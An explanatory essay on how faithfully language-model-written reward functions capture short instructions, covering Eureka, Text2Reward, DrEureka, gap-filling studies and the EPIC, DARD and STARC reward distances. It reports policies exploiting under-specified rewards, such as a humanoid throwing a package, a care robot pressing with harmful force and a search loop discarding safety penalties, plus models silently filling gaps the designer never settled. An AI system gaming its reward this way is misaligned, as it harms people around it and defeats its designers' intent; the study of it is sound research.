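# Measuring how faithful a reward function is to an underspecified instruction

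## What does it mean for a reward function to be faithful to an instruction?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a *reward function* assigns a number to what it did, and training adjusts the machine's behaviour to make those numbers as large as possible. For most of the field's history people wrote reward functions by hand, but since about 2023 researchers have also had language models write them, as short programs, from plain-language instructions such as "Bring the cup to the table." *Reward fidelity* is how well such a program expresses what the author of the instruction (the *designer*) wanted. Many reward functions fit an instruction this short. All of them reward getting the cup onto the table, but they differ in whether the robot may knock things over on the way, how close it may pass to people and how long it may take. The designer may not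 have thought about any of this.

### Why training follows the reward

The *agent* is whatever does the acting: a robot, a simulated body, a piece of software. At each step it receives an observation of its surroundings and takes an action, and the rule that picks the action is its *policy*. One run from start to finish leaves behind a *trajectory*, the sequence of observations and actions, which robotics papers also call a rollout. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards collected along it. Often a discount factor γ, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, write the aim of training in the standard form:

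J(π; R) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here π is the policy, R is the reward function, and sₜ and aₜ are the state of the world and the action at step t. E averages over any randomness in the world and the policy. Training searches for the π that maximizes J.

R is the only term in this formula that carries information about the task. The same reward can work under one training set-up and fail under another, so Liu and colleagues slightly overstate its role when they conclude that the choice of reward function entirely determines the behaviour the agent learns. But the instruction does not appear in the formula, so anything the designer wanted but R omits does not count. For example, *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) gives a reward of 1 to any trajectory that completes the task and 0 to any other. If the task is to open a drawer, a robot that wrenches the drawer open earns the same 1 as a robot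 that pulls it gently by the handle.

A reward this bare can also leave an agent with nothing to learn from, because an agent that starts by moving at random may never open the drawer. Designers therefore add *shaping* terms, which are small rewards for progress such as moving the hand towards the handle. These steps aren't goals in themselves, and each added term can introduce an error. The 2023 Eureka paper cites a survey of researchers and practitioners in which 92% said they designed rewards by trial and error and 89% considered the result suboptimal.

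### How a language model turns an instruction into reward code

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) was one of two systems that year that set the pattern for later work. It gave GPT-4 the instruction and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed, and GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward programs. The system trained a policy on each program that ran, then scored the policies with a *fitness function* F that came with the benchmark. It kept the best program and summarised in text how each term of that program's reward had risen or stayed flat during training. GPT-4 used the program and the summary to write 16 more candidates. Each search ran for five such rounds, and the team ran five searches per task. Formally, the search looks for the program R that maximises F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy produced by training on R.

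By this measure, the generated rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. F is narrow, though. For the instruction "To open the cabinet door" it checks whether the door's position exceeds 0.39, and for a humanoid told to run as fast as possible it measures the distance gained. Ma and colleagues warn that such a metric may not match what people intend. They repeated the humanoid task with a person describing what was wrong with its gait. A large majority of the 20 users who were shown videos of both versions preferred the one that had learned from these comments, although it ran a bit slower.

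*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) includes human feedback from the start because "Humans seldom specify precise intent in a single interaction". The model writes reward code from the instruction and a compact description of the environment as Python classes. The system runs the code to catch errors, which cut the error rate from 10% to almost nothing, and then trains a policy. The user watches videos of the policy and comments on them, and the comments go into the next prompt.

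The loop has changed less since then than the number of papers would suggest. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic's fellows programme, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, describes 14 published methods in a common five-stage format: generate candidate rewards, screen them, train policies, evaluate the policies, and select what to revise. It also shows one real round of Eureka on a task in which a robot arm must press a button. The model wrote eight reward programs from the same instruction, and all eight passed the check for errors. The policy trained on the best program pressed the button in 89% of attempts, while the policy trained on the worst never pressed it. Luck in training may account for some of that spread. Still, a reward program that a capable model wrote for a specific task can run without errors and fail to teach the task.

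Newer systems mostly change the feedback the model receives. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 breaks the instruction into subtasks and writes reward code with one term for each. After training, the model reviews recordings of the policy, scores each subtask between 0 and 1 and explains the score. It then revises both the subtasks and the code. The final evaluation separately measured whether the agent reached the goal and how well its behaviour fitted the instruction. Another model, GPT-4.1, rated the fit from videos on a five-point scale.

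Success rate and alignment score differed widely on one task, in which a humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. Early in the search, the policy already reached the target every time, but its alignment score was only 0.30 because the humanoid leaned on the package with its torso. Further rounds raised that score to 0.68. Eureka's reward, which led the humanoid to throw the package, scored 0.28, and the reward written by human experts scored 0.08. These alignment scores depend on one language model's judgement of the videos, so the exact values deserve some caution. Whatever the score, throwing the package violates the instruction to maintain contact and push it.

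### The cup, the vase and the person

In a small example, the instruction is "Bring the cup to the table" and the agent can take one of four trajectories. Trajectory A goes straight to the table in 4 steps and breaks a vase. B goes around the vase in 6 steps but passes close to a person. C keeps well clear of both and takes 10 steps. In D, the agent stays where it is. The reward is 10 points for delivering the cup, minus 0.5 for each step, with no discounting.

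Now take three reward functions that a language model might plausibly write. R1 contains only the delivery and the cost of steps. R2 also subtracts 6 if the vase breaks. R3 subtracts the same 6 for the vase and another 4 for passing close to the person. Liu and colleagues build rewards in just this way, as a weighted sum of modules that each cover one aspect of the task. The returns are:

| Trajectory | Steps | What happens | R1 | R2 | R3 |
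|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | delivers the cup, breaks the vase | **8** | 2 | 2 |
| B | 6 | delivers the cup, passes close to the person | 7 | **7** | 3 |
| C | 10 | delivers the cup, keeps clear of both | 5 | 5 | **5** |
| D | 0 | stays put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If training works perfectly, the agent takes the trajectory with the highest return, shown in bold. R1 therefore produces A, R2 produces B and R3 produces C. All three trajectories deliver the cup, so a fitness function that only checks whether the cup stands on the table gives each the maximum score. A Eureka-style loop that relied on this check would have no basis for choosing between them.

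The three readings also agree on most of the table. R1 and R2 differ only in the value they assign to A, and R2 and R3 differ only in the value they assign to B. If there were no vase on the direct route and nobody in the room, no test of behaviour could distinguish the three readings.

### Three questions inside one word

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that steer agents through language, requires reward code to "accurately reflect the original natural-language intent". This requirement combines three separate questions: whether the code matches the wording of the instruction, whether it matches what the designer wanted, and whether the designer wanted anything definite on the point at issue.

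Whether code matches the words is the easiest of these to check, because one can often do so without going back to the designer. R1, R2 and R3 all pass. A program that confused the robot's hand with the cup, and so rewarded the distance between the hand and the table, would fail because an empty hand would earn full reward. Language models do make mistakes of this sort. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined generated rewards for tasks with keys, doors and corridors in a small grid world and found two recurring faults. The first was code based on a misreading of what the simulator's variables and actions mean. The second, which they call reward flooding, was that bonuses for intermediate steps accumulate whether or not the agent makes progress on the task. In the cup example, a bonus of 1 for every step spent holding the cup would cause reward flooding.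 Each extra step would then add 1 and subtract 0.5, so the agent would gain by carrying the cup around for as long as the run allows.

Faults like these look much like ordinary bugs, and similar methods can repair them. When Wang and colleagues gave the model a diagnosis of what had gone wrong, success on one task rose from 31.2% to 86.7%, though results varied widely between runs. In a later comparison using newer models, including Claude Opus 5, they provided a full description of the environment and a list of common faults from the start. None of the six comparisons then showed a statistically reliable gain from the repair step. I don't think this means the problem has vanished, but much of it seems to have come from how little the first prompt told the model.

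Whether the code matches what the designer wanted is a separate question, which the instruction alone can't answer. If the designer is fond of the vase but didn't think to mention it, R1 matches the instruction perfectly but not what the designer wanted. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a more serious case from a benchmark of simulated care tasks. A policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3 kilonewtons, which is enough to cause severe pain and clearly unacceptable to any designer.

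Watching the designer do the task would only partly help. *Masked IRL* (2025), a paper on learning rewards from demonstrations combined with language, points out that many reward functions can explain the same demonstration. If the designer carried the cup along route B, that would rule out R1 and R3. It would not show how much the vase matters, because any vase penalty above 1 point makes B the best route when there is no penalty for closeness.

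Research on software agents divides the problem in the same way. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) separates the question of whether an instruction expresses the intended task from the question of whether the tests express the instruction. Both questions assume that an intended task exists.

The remaining question casts doubt on that assumption. A designer who cares about the vase may have no view on how close the robot should be allowed to pass to a person, at least until somebody asks or the robot passes close to someone. In that case, no fact about the designer makes R3 more faithful than R2, or the other way round.

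A little evidence suggests that people's standards are less settled on such points than on whether the task got done. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two authors rated videos of trained policies for completion and for naturalness, meaning whether the agent did the task the way the rater expected. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness. Two people can disagree even when each has a definite standard, so the raters' confidence is more relevant. They were highly confident in all 73 naturalness ratings of simulated humanoids, whose movements were nearly always grotesque, but in only 60% of those for robot-arm tasks and 47% of those for the care tasks. Some of that doubt may come from the videos not showing things that matter, such as contact force, and two raters is a very small sample.

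The formal definitions in this literature compare the policy with different things, and none allows for a designer who has not decided what they want. Eureka's F compares it with a metric from the benchmark. Lee and colleagues use a score S(π, I), which compares it with the instruction I. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) defines a *behavioural gap*, the average over trajectories τ of a discrepancy d(τ, T) between what the robot does and what the user intended by the task T. Its example is a four-legged robot that, told to trot, pulls itself along on its front legs, drags its hind legs and still earns a high reward.

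Sadikoglu and colleagues call d an implicit human criterion and do not compute it during the search. Instead, they use a model that takes videos as input. But the definition requires d to have a value for every trajectory, and it is hard to say what that value would be for route B if the designer has never thought about the person in the room.

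## What does a short instruction leave open, and how do language models fill it in?

A designer can give the instruction "Bring the cup to the table" without saying how close the route may come to a person in the room. A reward function can't leave this open, because it has to give every route a number, and it does so even if the code has no term for closeness. Whoever writes the reward code therefore decides every point that the instruction left open. When a language model writes the code, it makes these decisions, often without indicating that the instruction left anything open.

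Short instructions don't fully specify the final state, how to reach it and what may be disturbed along the way, how the behaviour should look, or how much safety margin to keep. The cases below are good evidence of what people forget to mention, but most come from 2023 and 2024 and involve GPT-4, so they show little about what current models can do.

### The end state

An instruction can leave even its stated goal ambiguous. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 write a reward function for "control the Ant to lie down", where the Ant is a simulated four-legged robot. The robot learned to lie down, but after watching the video, the user commented that "the Ant's torso should be top down, not bottom up". GPT-4 rewrote the reward function, and the robot then learned to lie down the way the user wanted.

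The robot had little trouble lying down. When Xie and colleagues tested a reward that GPT-4 had written for this task without feedback, they agreed from the videos that the robot succeeded in 98 of 100 runs. Such a count distinguishes the two orientations only if the person counting already has one in mind. The correction is also ambiguous, since "top down" could mean that the top of the torso faces the floor. GPT-4 guessed correctly, but this is a single case, and Xie and colleagues played the user themselves.

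Xie and colleagues also discuss the instruction "clean up the desk", which they consider hard to learn from. To make the task easier to learn, they suggest telling the robot to pick up the items and put them in the drawer below, and they describe the two instructions as having the same intent. The longer version does give the robot intermediate goals, but it also seems to change the task by specifying where everything ends up. A designer who gave the original instruction might have wanted the papers in a neat pile on the desk.

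### Means and side effects

Someone who tells a robot to open a cabinet may not say whether it should pull the handle or the edge of the door, and either would work. Xie and colleagues prefer the handle because pulling it is less likely to damage the furniture and the robot, though they offer this as an illustration and did not train a robot each way. Eureka's test for its own cabinet task measures only how far the door has moved, so it would pass both methods.

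In this illustration the user can repair the gap by adding "use the door handles". The comment specifies a method, but the reason for it is to avoid a side effect, damage to the furniture. A reward for touching the handle follows the comment literally, and a robot that yanks the handle until it bends would still earn it. If the model instead writes a reward that penalises force on the furniture, that reward relies on a guess about the user's reason, and it would also protect the hinges. The vase involves the same kind of gap. "Go around the vase" and "don't break things" both produce route B or C in the example, but if somebody puts a lamp next to the vase, only the second instruction covers the lamp.

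### Style

Two policies can reach the same result by acceptable means and still look very different. In the Eureka study, most of the 20 viewers preferred a slower humanoid with a steadier gait, which had learned from a person's comments, to a faster one. Ma and colleagues give "running with natural gait" as an example of a wish that is hard to express as a fitness function. They kept the comments colloquial so that giving them would require no expertise. GPT-4 wrote only one reward per round.

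However, the instruction was to make the humanoid run as fast as possible, which, taken literally, favours the version that most viewers rejected. Perhaps nobody who writes "as fast as possible" means it without limits, and a faithful reader should know that. Or perhaps the viewers liked something that the instruction did not ask for. The study does not show which explanation is right, because the viewers were students from outside the project, not the people who gave the instruction. All 20 also judged the same pair of videos, so their agreement covers only those two runs.

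A later experiment shows a similar conflict between scores and people's impressions. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) asked five volunteers to choose between pairs of short clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window. Each clip's score under the task's original reward appeared above it. In comparisons like the one the paper illustrates, most volunteers chose the lower-scoring clip, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. The paper makes this observation without giving a rate for the whole study. Since these volunteers could see the scores and still chose against them, they were judging something the task's reward left out.

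### Safety margins

A short instruction can leave safety unstated, and the search for a good reward can make this gap worse. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), which extended Eureka from simulation to real robots, explains how. Suppose the model proposes two rewards for walking, one with a penalty on motor force and one without. The policy trained on the second can drive its motors harder, which often makes it faster in the simulator. If the fitness function measures speed, the loop discards the reward with the safety penalty and prompts the model for variations on the other.

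The same thing happens in the cup example if the loop scores each policy only by delivery and time taken, the two terms in R1. Route A then ranks first, and the loop keeps R1, although the model also generated R2 and R3.

DrEureka's remedy was to give GPT-4 a separate *safety instruction* alongside the task description, telling it to consider terms for stability, smoothness and other desirable features of the behaviour. The team could have added penalties by hand after the search, but somebody would have had to define them, and a penalty that outweighs everything else makes a robot too cautious to be useful. In the cup example, an extra penalty of 0.6 for every step in motion would bring all three deliveries below zero under R3, so the robot would do best to stay where it is.

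The team tested the result on a small four-legged robot that had to walk along a five-metre track at 2 metres per second. The policy from plain Eureka did not move forward. DrEureka's policies averaged 1.66 metres per second, and the best reached 1.83. This comparison overstates the effect of the safety instruction because DrEureka, unlike plain Eureka, also used *domain randomization*, which varied friction, mass and other physical properties during training so that the policy would cope with the real world. The closer comparison is with the DrEureka reward trained without randomization, which reached 1.21 metres per second and covered 4.17 metres on average.

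A rise from 0 to 1.21 is still large, but it appears to rest on one reward function from each search, so some of it may reflect which reward each search happened to find. The team also measured speed and distance, not safety itself. The safety instruction was useful because it let the robot walk outside the simulator, which the designer had wanted all along. In the cup example, by contrast, caution makes the route longer, because keeping clear of the person takes 10 steps instead of 6.

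Asking for safety also leaves open how large the safety penalty should be. Suppose the designer adds "and be careful around people", and the model includes a penalty for passing close to them. With the vase penalty at 6, route B is worth 7 minus the new penalty, and route C is worth 5. A penalty of 4, as in R3, sends the robot along C. A penalty of 1 leaves B ahead by 6 to 5, so the robot still passes close to the person, even though anyone who checks the code will find a safety term.

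In a similar example, Cao and colleagues start from the instruction "The car needs to drive around obstacles and reach the goal location" and derive a reward of −1 within a distance of 0.1 from an obstacle, 10 near the goal and 0 elsewhere. The instruction doesn't specify the distance or the reward values. They add that one would also want the car to pass obstacles at a safe speed without slowing down more than necessary, but that such preferences are difficult to specify directly.

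### A walking speed that nobody asked for

The clearest record of a model filling a gap is a reward that GPT-5 wrote for Cao and colleagues. The task was Walker, a standard benchmark in which a simulated two-legged robot moves in a vertical plane. The prompt said that the robot "is required to walk normally" and included the simulator's source file without the benchmark's own reward. Three constants in that file matter here: a standing height of 1.2 metres, a walking speed of 1 metre per second and a running speed of 8. GPT-5's reward for each moment comes to:

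R = exp(−½((v − 1)/0.25)²) + 0.5 · (u + 1)/2 + 0.5 · exp(−½((h − 1.2)/0.2)²)

Here v is the forward speed, u is 1 when the torso is upright and −1 when it is upside down, and h is the height of the torso. The first and last terms are bell curves, so they peak at exactly 1 metre per second and 1.2 metres and fall away on both sides. The benchmark's reward multiplies a posture term by a speed term. Its speed term rises until the robot reaches 1 metre per second and then stays level. For a robot with an upright torso at the right height, the two formulas give the following shares of the maximum reward:

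| Forward speed (m/s) | GPT-5's reward | Benchmark's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Cao and colleagues point out that GPT-5's reward penalises walking faster than 1 metre per second and standing taller than 1.2 metres, neither of which the task treats as a mistake. They also criticise the reward at the top of the table for giving a robot half the available reward when it stands still. Its bell curve for speed is almost flat near zero, so a robot that hasn't learned to walk gets little extra reward for starting to move. They blame this for slower learning on the walking task.

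The code rewards standing still, which is a fault on any reading of "walk", because standing is not walking. But the fault is mainly in how the reward guides training. A robot that walks still gets the highest reward, so perfect training would produce one.

At high speeds, GPT-5's reward arguably fits the instruction better than the benchmark does. The benchmark gives full marks at 8 metres per second, which the same source file calls running. A designer who asked for a normal walk would have good reason to complain about a sprint, which GPT-5's penalty on speed would have prevented.

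The right reward is harder to judge at 1.5 metres per second, where GPT-5's reward drops by almost half, because nothing in "walk normally" puts a limit between 1 and 1.5. The target came from a constant in the file, and nothing in the prompt fixed the width of the curve at 0.25. The wording gives even less support for the penalty on height, and a designer asked about a torso at 1.3 metres would probably have no opinion.

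Cao and colleagues treat this code as a first guess at the reward and add a learned correction to it. The correction comes from comparisons between pairs of clips, which is a sensible way to find out about wishes that people can't put into words. In the main experiments, however, a program made the comparisons, and it always chose the clip that scored higher under the benchmark's reward. On the walking task, this trains the correction to remove both the penalty for sprinting and the reward for standing still. The benchmark's reward, rather than GPT-5, then determines what the instruction left open, still without any input from the designer.

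### Gaps outside the reward

Some systems now have language models write more than the reward, which leaves the models more gaps to fill. Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as MDP Designers*, describe ARPG, a chain of language-model calls that turns a task description into a complete training set-up, including what the robot observes, what it can do, what it is rewarded for and when a run ends. One of their examples is "make the humanoid walk forward without falling".

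From this sentence and a file describing the robot, ARPG produces a run length of 16 seconds, a forward axis, and a body height below which the robot counts as fallen. It also adds goals that the sentence doesn't mention, such as keeping the torso upright, holding the heading and not drifting sideways. These are reasonable choices, and training could not start without most of them. But the height threshold now defines falling, so a robot that only crouches too low counts as having fallen.

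ARPG has the model rate its own confidence in each modelling step. If the score is too low, another model call goes through a checklist and sends the step back with a diagnosis. For the step that extracts the task's parameters, the checklist covers important values and their limits, consistent units and possible contradictions. These checks catch mistakes, but a plausible value for something the designer never mentioned should pass, because it has the right units and contradicts nothing.

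The system stores every intermediate decision in a readable log, where a designer could find the fall threshold and change it. The threshold is easier to find there than in a bare reward program, where it may be one number among dozens. The log helps only if somebody reads it, and the automated evaluation of ARPG involved no human intervention.

### How often do models guess right?

The most systematic measurement of how often models fill gaps the way people want concerns text instead of reward code. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. For each task they collected 20 requirements that a developer might have, such as warning travellers about the weather. The candidates came from published prompts, brainstorming by a language model and an analysis of faulty outputs. Three people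 then reviewed them, and a requirement stayed on the list if at least one person considered it important.

Each prompt in the main experiment stated 10 of the 20 requirements and omitted the rest. Scripts and language-model judges checked the outputs against each requirement. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, the judges' verdicts matched theirs 95.6% of the time. The experiment used Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini.

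In 41.1% of cases, a model met an omitted requirement in more than 98% of its outputs. Omitting a requirement still lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average. Models passed the 98% mark on 70.7% of omitted format requirements, such as starting with a summary, but on only 22.9% of conditional ones, such as the weather warning.

That last number is the worrying one for reward code, because the vase and the person are both conditional requirements. They matter only when something fragile stands on the route or somebody is in the room. The exact rate won't carry over from travel advice to robotics, but the reason for it might. Yang and colleagues suggest that format preferences are nearly universal and that models acquire them in training, whereas conditional requirements concern corner cases that are hard to predict. Developers don't seem to make up for this in their prompts.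 Models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from published prompts even without being told, so developers often specify things the model would have done anyway.

The 41.1% measures agreement with a list of requirements rather than with any particular designer's wishes. A requirement needed only one annotator's vote to be listed, so the other two may not have cared about it. Yang and colleagues define underspecification as the omission of *essential* requirements that leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. They accept that some developers don't care about a given point, but argue that even these developers may want the system to behave the same way each time so that its users know what to expect.

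Yang and colleagues found that how well a model met a requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the requirement was unstated. They also compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3. After an update, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost double the share for stated ones. Given the same prompts, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May 2024 version to produce text that was easy to skim.

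When a provider updates a model, the new version can interpret the same instruction differently. One version may include a penalty for breaking the vase and the next may not. A reward designer who tested the first version and found the vase intact would have no reason to suspect a change. Some of this variation occurs even within a single round of Eureka, since each candidate program can fill the gaps differently.

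### Why not state everything?

Spelling out more requirements leaves less open, but in tests by Yang and colleagues, models met a smaller share of them. When a prompt contained a single requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 requirements, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%.

Some requirements conflicted, as when a request for skimmable text clashed with other rules about format. Models also followed many other requirements less reliably without any obvious conflict. With the longer prompts, for example, GPT-4o became much less likely to use analogies and examples. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a limited ability to follow many instructions at once. All the models they tested date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well cope with 19 requirements. But a more capable model doesn't remove conflicts between requirements. A designer who wants a robot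 to deliver a cup quickly and also keep clear of people still has to say how many extra steps it should take to keep its distance.

Yang and colleagues got better results by stating only some of the requirements. Their search program tried different subsets and kept the one with the best results across the whole list, including the requirements left unstated. With Llama 3.3, this raised the average rate from 79.7% to 83.5% and cut prompt length by more than 40%. A short instruction can thus work better than a complete one if it omits what the model does by default. However, the program needed all 20 requirements and a test for each to find that instruction, and a designer who has never thought about the person in the room will not have a requirement or a test that covers them.

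## How is fidelity measured against a single reference reward?

Most evaluations of reward code measure how far the generated code departs from a *reference reward*, which is one reward function, success test or score treated as the correct reading of the instruction. They don't account for what the designer had and hadn't decided. Behavioural measures use the reference to score a policy trained on the generated code. Direct measures compare the two reward functions mathematically, without training a policy.

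### Training a policy and scoring it

Eureka's fitness function and the unit tests that score coding agents are behavioural measures, so they assess the behaviour the designer will actually get. But the score depends on how well training went as well as on the reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that a good reward can fail because the training algorithm failed to optimise it, and that a bad reward can pass because it happens to produce the right behaviour in the test environment.

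The cup example shows how a bad reward can pass testing. Suppose R3 describes what the designer wants, and it ranks the three deliveries C, B, A. A generated reward that ranks them C, A, B also sends the robot along C, so the trained robot scores perfectly on every test. If somebody later blocks route C with a chair, the robot takes route A and breaks the vase.

### Comparing returns in the cup example

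A direct measure can catch this, because it also looks at trajectories that the trained robot would never choose. In the simplest version, one takes a set of trajectories, computes the return of each under both rewards, and checks how closely the two lists of numbers rise and fall together. Gleave and colleagues call this *episode-return correlation*. It uses the Pearson correlation ρ, which is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, and −1 when the two are exactly opposed. The *Pearson distance* turns ρ into a number between 0 and 1:

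D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Unrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71.

For trajectories A to D, the returns are 8, 7, 5, 0 under R1 and 2, 7, 5, 0 under R2. Subtracting the averages, 5 and 3.5, leaves 3, 2, 0, −5 and −1.5, 3.5, 1.5, −3.5. The products of the paired differences sum to 20, and their squares sum to 38 for R1 and 29 for R2. So ρ = 20/√(38 × 29) ≈ 0.60, and the distance is about 0.45. The same calculation gives distances of 0.48 for R1 and R3, and 0.34 for R2 and R3. R2 and R3 are the closest pair, which seems right because both protect the vase.

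The distance between two rewards is the same in both directions, but the regret can differ. *Regret* is the return lost, as judged by one reward, when the agent was trained on another. A robot trained on R1 takes route A and breaks a vase. That route is worth 2 under R2, while the best route is worth 7, so the regret is 5. A robot trained on R2 takes route B, which has two unnecessary steps. That route is worth 7 under R1, while the best route is worth 8, so the regret is only 1. The distance is 0.45 in both cases.

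The distances also depend heavily on which trajectories are in the sample:

| Sample | R1 and R2 | R1 and R3 | R2 and R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D once each | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| without A | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| without D | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| D 97 times, the others once each | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Without A, R1 and R2 look identical, because A is the only trajectory on which they differ. Without D, R1 and R3 are as far apart as two rewards can be, because R3's return is exactly 10 minus R1's on the three routes that deliver the cup, which reverses their ranking. The moderate-looking 0.48 comes entirely from both rewards giving staying put a lower return than delivering the cup. The last row represents a robot that moves at random and hardly ever reaches the table, so failures dominate the sample and all three readings look fairly similar.

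Episode-return correlation has another weakness: when starting points vary, shaping terms that don't affect the optimal behaviour can change the distance to almost any value. Gleave and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated point that moves along a line, and it gave a distance of 0.56 between two rewards that lead to the same optimal behaviour. The cup example avoids this problem because every run starts in the same place and the rewards contain no shaping terms.

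### EPIC

The main proposal in "Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions", *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC), compares rewards for single transitions instead of whole trajectories. A transition consists of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. Before comparing the rewards, EPIC removes differences that can't affect which policy is best.

The main difference of this sort is *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Φ assigns a number to every state, for example how close the cup is to the table. The robot gains reward as it approaches the table and loses it if it retreats. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel, except the first and last. In the endless, discounted runs that the theory assumes, the last term shrinks to zero, and the first doesn't depend on what the robot does. A bonus for every step spent holding the cup is not potential shaping,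 because no later step cancels it.

To remove the shaping, EPIC replaces each reward function with a *canonically shaped* version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are states drawn independently from the same distribution, and A is a randomly drawn action. If someone has added potential shaping, the reward for the transition contains an extra −Φ(s), and subtracting the average reward for leaving s cancels it. Adding the discounted average reward for leaving s′ cancels γΦ(s′) in the same way. The last term removes the constant that remains. EPIC then draws transitions from a chosen *coverage distribution* and takes the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards:

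D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) = √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between C(R_A) and C(R_B)

Adding potential shaping or a constant to either reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change the distance. Rewards that differ only in these ways have the same optimal policies in any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, regardless of its transition dynamics or where the agent starts.

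Gleave and colleagues illustrate this on a grid of nine squares. A sparse reward and a dense one look very different, but their EPIC distance is 0. Two other rewards, Path and Cliff, have a distance of 0.27, even though they produce the same best route when every move goes as planned. Watching the trained agent would therefore suggest that they are equivalent. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under Cliff is to take a safer row and accept a small penalty, because falling off the cliff carries a larger one.

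EPIC also comes with a guarantee about regret. Let π_A and π_B be the best policies for R_A and R_B, and let G_A be the expected return under R_A. Then:

G_A(π_A) − G_A(π_B) ≤ 16 K ‖R_A‖₂ D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ)

‖R_A‖₂ measures the overall size of the rewards. K measures how well the coverage distribution covers the two policies' behavior. At every time step, neither policy may make any transition more than K times as often as that transition occurs in the coverage distribution. If a policy makes a transition that never occurs in that distribution, no finite K exists and the guarantee does not apply.

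This bound is numerically very loose. With 100 states and four actions, uniform coverage guarantees only that K is at most 40,000, and a discount factor of 0.99 multiplies the bound by another 100. The theorem is more useful for showing that regret goes to zero as the distance does.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze. They learned a reward by each of four methods and measured its distance from the true reward, using transitions from random movement. Two of the learned rewards had distances of 0.04 and 0.07, and policies trained on them scored −5.5 and −5.6 under the true reward, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward. The other two had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their policies scored −27.3 and −30.7. The two rewards with small distances also did well when the researchers moved the wall of the maze.

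They then built a reward called Mirage to make the measure fail. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it gives more reward than at the goal. Random movement rarely reaches that spot, so Mirage's distance was 0.02, smaller than that of any learned reward, yet the policy trained on it scored −30.4. Mixing random and expert runs raised the distance to 0.40, because the mixed runs often got round the wall and then strayed from the goal.

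The vase example has the same problem. A sample in which no robot goes near the vase can't distinguish R1 from R2, so whoever chooses the sample has to know that vases matter.

### Which transitions should count?

EPIC averages over all pairs of states, including pairs that no action connects. For the cup robot, this includes the reward for jumping from the hallway to the table in a single step. Reward code returns a number for that jump, but nobody designed it to give a meaningful one.

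Wulfe and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with the *Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance* (DARD). Its canonical form is:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

The formula resembles EPIC's, but S′ is now a state the agent can reach from s, and S″ is one it can reach from s′. Most of the averages therefore cover transitions that can happen. However, the last term still pairs S′ with S″, and S″ may not be reachable from S′.

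*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which DARD assigns a positive distance to two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions. Three states follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does, and both rewards are zero on every possible transition. *STARC* also notes that nobody has proved a regret bound for DARD.

Their own family of measures, *Standardised Reward Comparison* (STARC), treats more rewards as equivalent. Suppose an attempt to grasp the cup succeeds half the time. A reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure has the same average as a reward of 5 either way, so in that environment the two rank all policies alike. EPIC and DARD don't remove this difference. STARC does, for example with the canonical form

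C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is drawn from what actually follows action a in state s, and V(s) is the expected future return from s under some fixed policy, which may be a random one. The method then divides each canonical reward by its size and measures the distance between the results. This distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

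STARC's regret bound covers any two policies, not just optimal ones. If R_B rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

J_A(π₁) − J_A(π₂) ≤ U · (max J_A − min J_A) · d(R_A, R_B)

where J_A is the expected return under R_A and U is a constant. The bracket is the gap between the best and worst returns that any policy can get, so the bound limits the share of the available return that switching policies can lose. EPIC's bound is relative to the size of the numbers in R_A instead. Those numbers can be huge even when all policies do about equally well, for instance if the code assigns −1,000 to walking through a wall. Skalse and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound: a large STARC distance means that some switch which R_B approves of really does lose a lot under R_A.

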